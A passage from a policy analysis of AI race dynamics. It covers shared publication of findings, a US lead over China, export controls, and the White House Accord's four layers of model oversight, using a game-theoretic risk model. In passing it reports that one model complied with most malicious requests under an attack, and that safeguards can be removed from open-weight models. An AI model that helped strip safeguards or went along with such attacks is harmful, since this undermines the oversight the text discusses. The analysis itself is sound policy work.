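Publication also changes how a lab weighs the danger. With separate frontiers, a lab that speeds up alone gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but adds only a third of the danger that all three labs would add by speeding up together. With a shared frontier, it still adds a third of the danger, but it also brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much. The benefit and the danger are then reduced in the same proportion, so the lab's best choice is also the best one for the group.

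This works only if publication is complete and immediate. At Gan's κ, a three-month delay allows a head start that multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by up to 1.25. The delay matters more in a fast takeoff. If capability doubles every month, findings published three months late date from when the leader's models were an eighth as capable.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a lab that hid its own discoveries and used everyone else's would pull ahead. Auditors would have to verify that labs had shared all their discoveries, including those that AI systems had made and no human researcher had read.

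Foreign labs could read the published findings without contributing any. If the findings were shared only among American companies, thousands of employees at competing firms would have to keep them secret. The more useful the findings were, the more a foreign government would spend on stealing them. Open research can also help people who want to misuse AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Gan's labs would share findings rather than weights, but detailed findings would make it easier for others to build such a model.

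### Giving one side a longer lead

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should build a large lead over China in AI. It thinks they could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if they tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese labs from training models on the outputs of American ones. It expects that in a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if it were well behind.

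The 2013 model supports part of this argument, since a longer lead makes the leader safer, but it assumes a single leader. A country can be two years ahead while its own companies are only weeks apart, and China falling behind would not reduce the pressure OpenAI faces from Anthropic. A national lead gives the companies room to slow down only if a common rule also stops them from racing one another.

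Leading labs can use each month of their lead only once. If American labs in Gan's scenario used a 12-month lead to slow down, they would take 30 months instead of 18, which would reduce their risk from 75 to 47 percent. A rival that started a year later and raced at full speed would finish at the same time. With a 24-month lead, the American labs could slow down by the same amount and still finish a year ahead. In both cases, the rival's own AI would add to the danger.

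A leader may also use its lead to go faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, though he thinks the leading company has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices. Anthropic also has a commercial incentive to recommend export and copying restrictions, since they would protect it from competitors.

Rivals would also respond. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to use its lead to dominate them, they would see losing as worse and sabotage as more attractive. A similar problem arises in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a safe leader pauses and a desperate follower keeps racing.

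Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is a reason to prefer that American labs lead. But if Chinese labs take fewer precautions partly because they are behind, putting them further behind could make them even less careful.

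It is also uncertain whether chip controls could produce such a lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Anthropic's own chief science officer wrote in December that better algorithms had dominated recent progress, and algorithms are easier to steal than chips. Anthropic answers that discovering algorithms takes computing power too. That protects the lead only as long as the discoveries stay secret.

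### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats;
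- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

Gan argues that the accord leaves the incentive to race unchanged because every lab can still choose its own speed. Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's chance of winning by as much as before, and the lab still bears only part of the added danger. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

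The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work, though labs in the model respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original pace. The labs would then raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent. Forcing them to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety would lower the risk to 4 percent under the best common rule, compared with 54 percent if they race.

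Binding audits could probably do more than Gan's model suggests, because labs in that model cannot cut their safety budgets. If racers can cut safety, as in the 2013 model, an enforceable minimum level of safety would directly limit the danger. However, the accord has no penalties. It also does not require companies to publish audit results, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer supplier. If they could, companies might have a commercial reason to be careful.

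### What has to be ready before takeoff

Some of these measures could take effect within weeks, but most depend on laws, inspectors or agreements that take much longer to create.

| Measure | Needed before takeoff | Possible within a takeoff of months |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Signatures from every competitor and an authority that can collect | Very little, since a clear leader may refuse to sign |
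| Common speed limit | Legal powers, inspectors and penalties | A regulator can tighten an existing limit, and companies can delay their own training runs |
| Publication | Auditors with full access and rules on what to publish | Labs can release findings in a day if they are still willing |
| Longer national lead | Export controls and strong security against theft | Existing controls have a growing effect, but new ones do little at first |
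| Safety audits | Evaluators inside the companies | Evaluators can report problems, and stop work if the law lets them |

Export controls take effect slowly because they do not remove the chips a rival already has. Suppose a rival's computing power would double every six months without controls, and controls stop all new supply. After three months, the rival has 71 percent of the compute it would have had, and after 18 months it has an eighth. In Gan's model, research speed depends on the square root of compute, so at a given capability the rival's research after three months runs at 84 percent of its speed without controls, and after 18 months at 35 percent. Real controls would do less, because China makes some chips itself and smugglers bring in others.

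Legislation may come too late for a takeoff that starts soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI bills have largely stalled in the United States, but this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They may still face opposition from the White House. The AI Futures Project's methods put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, which would give the new Congress about one to eighteen months to pass a law and put inspectors in place.
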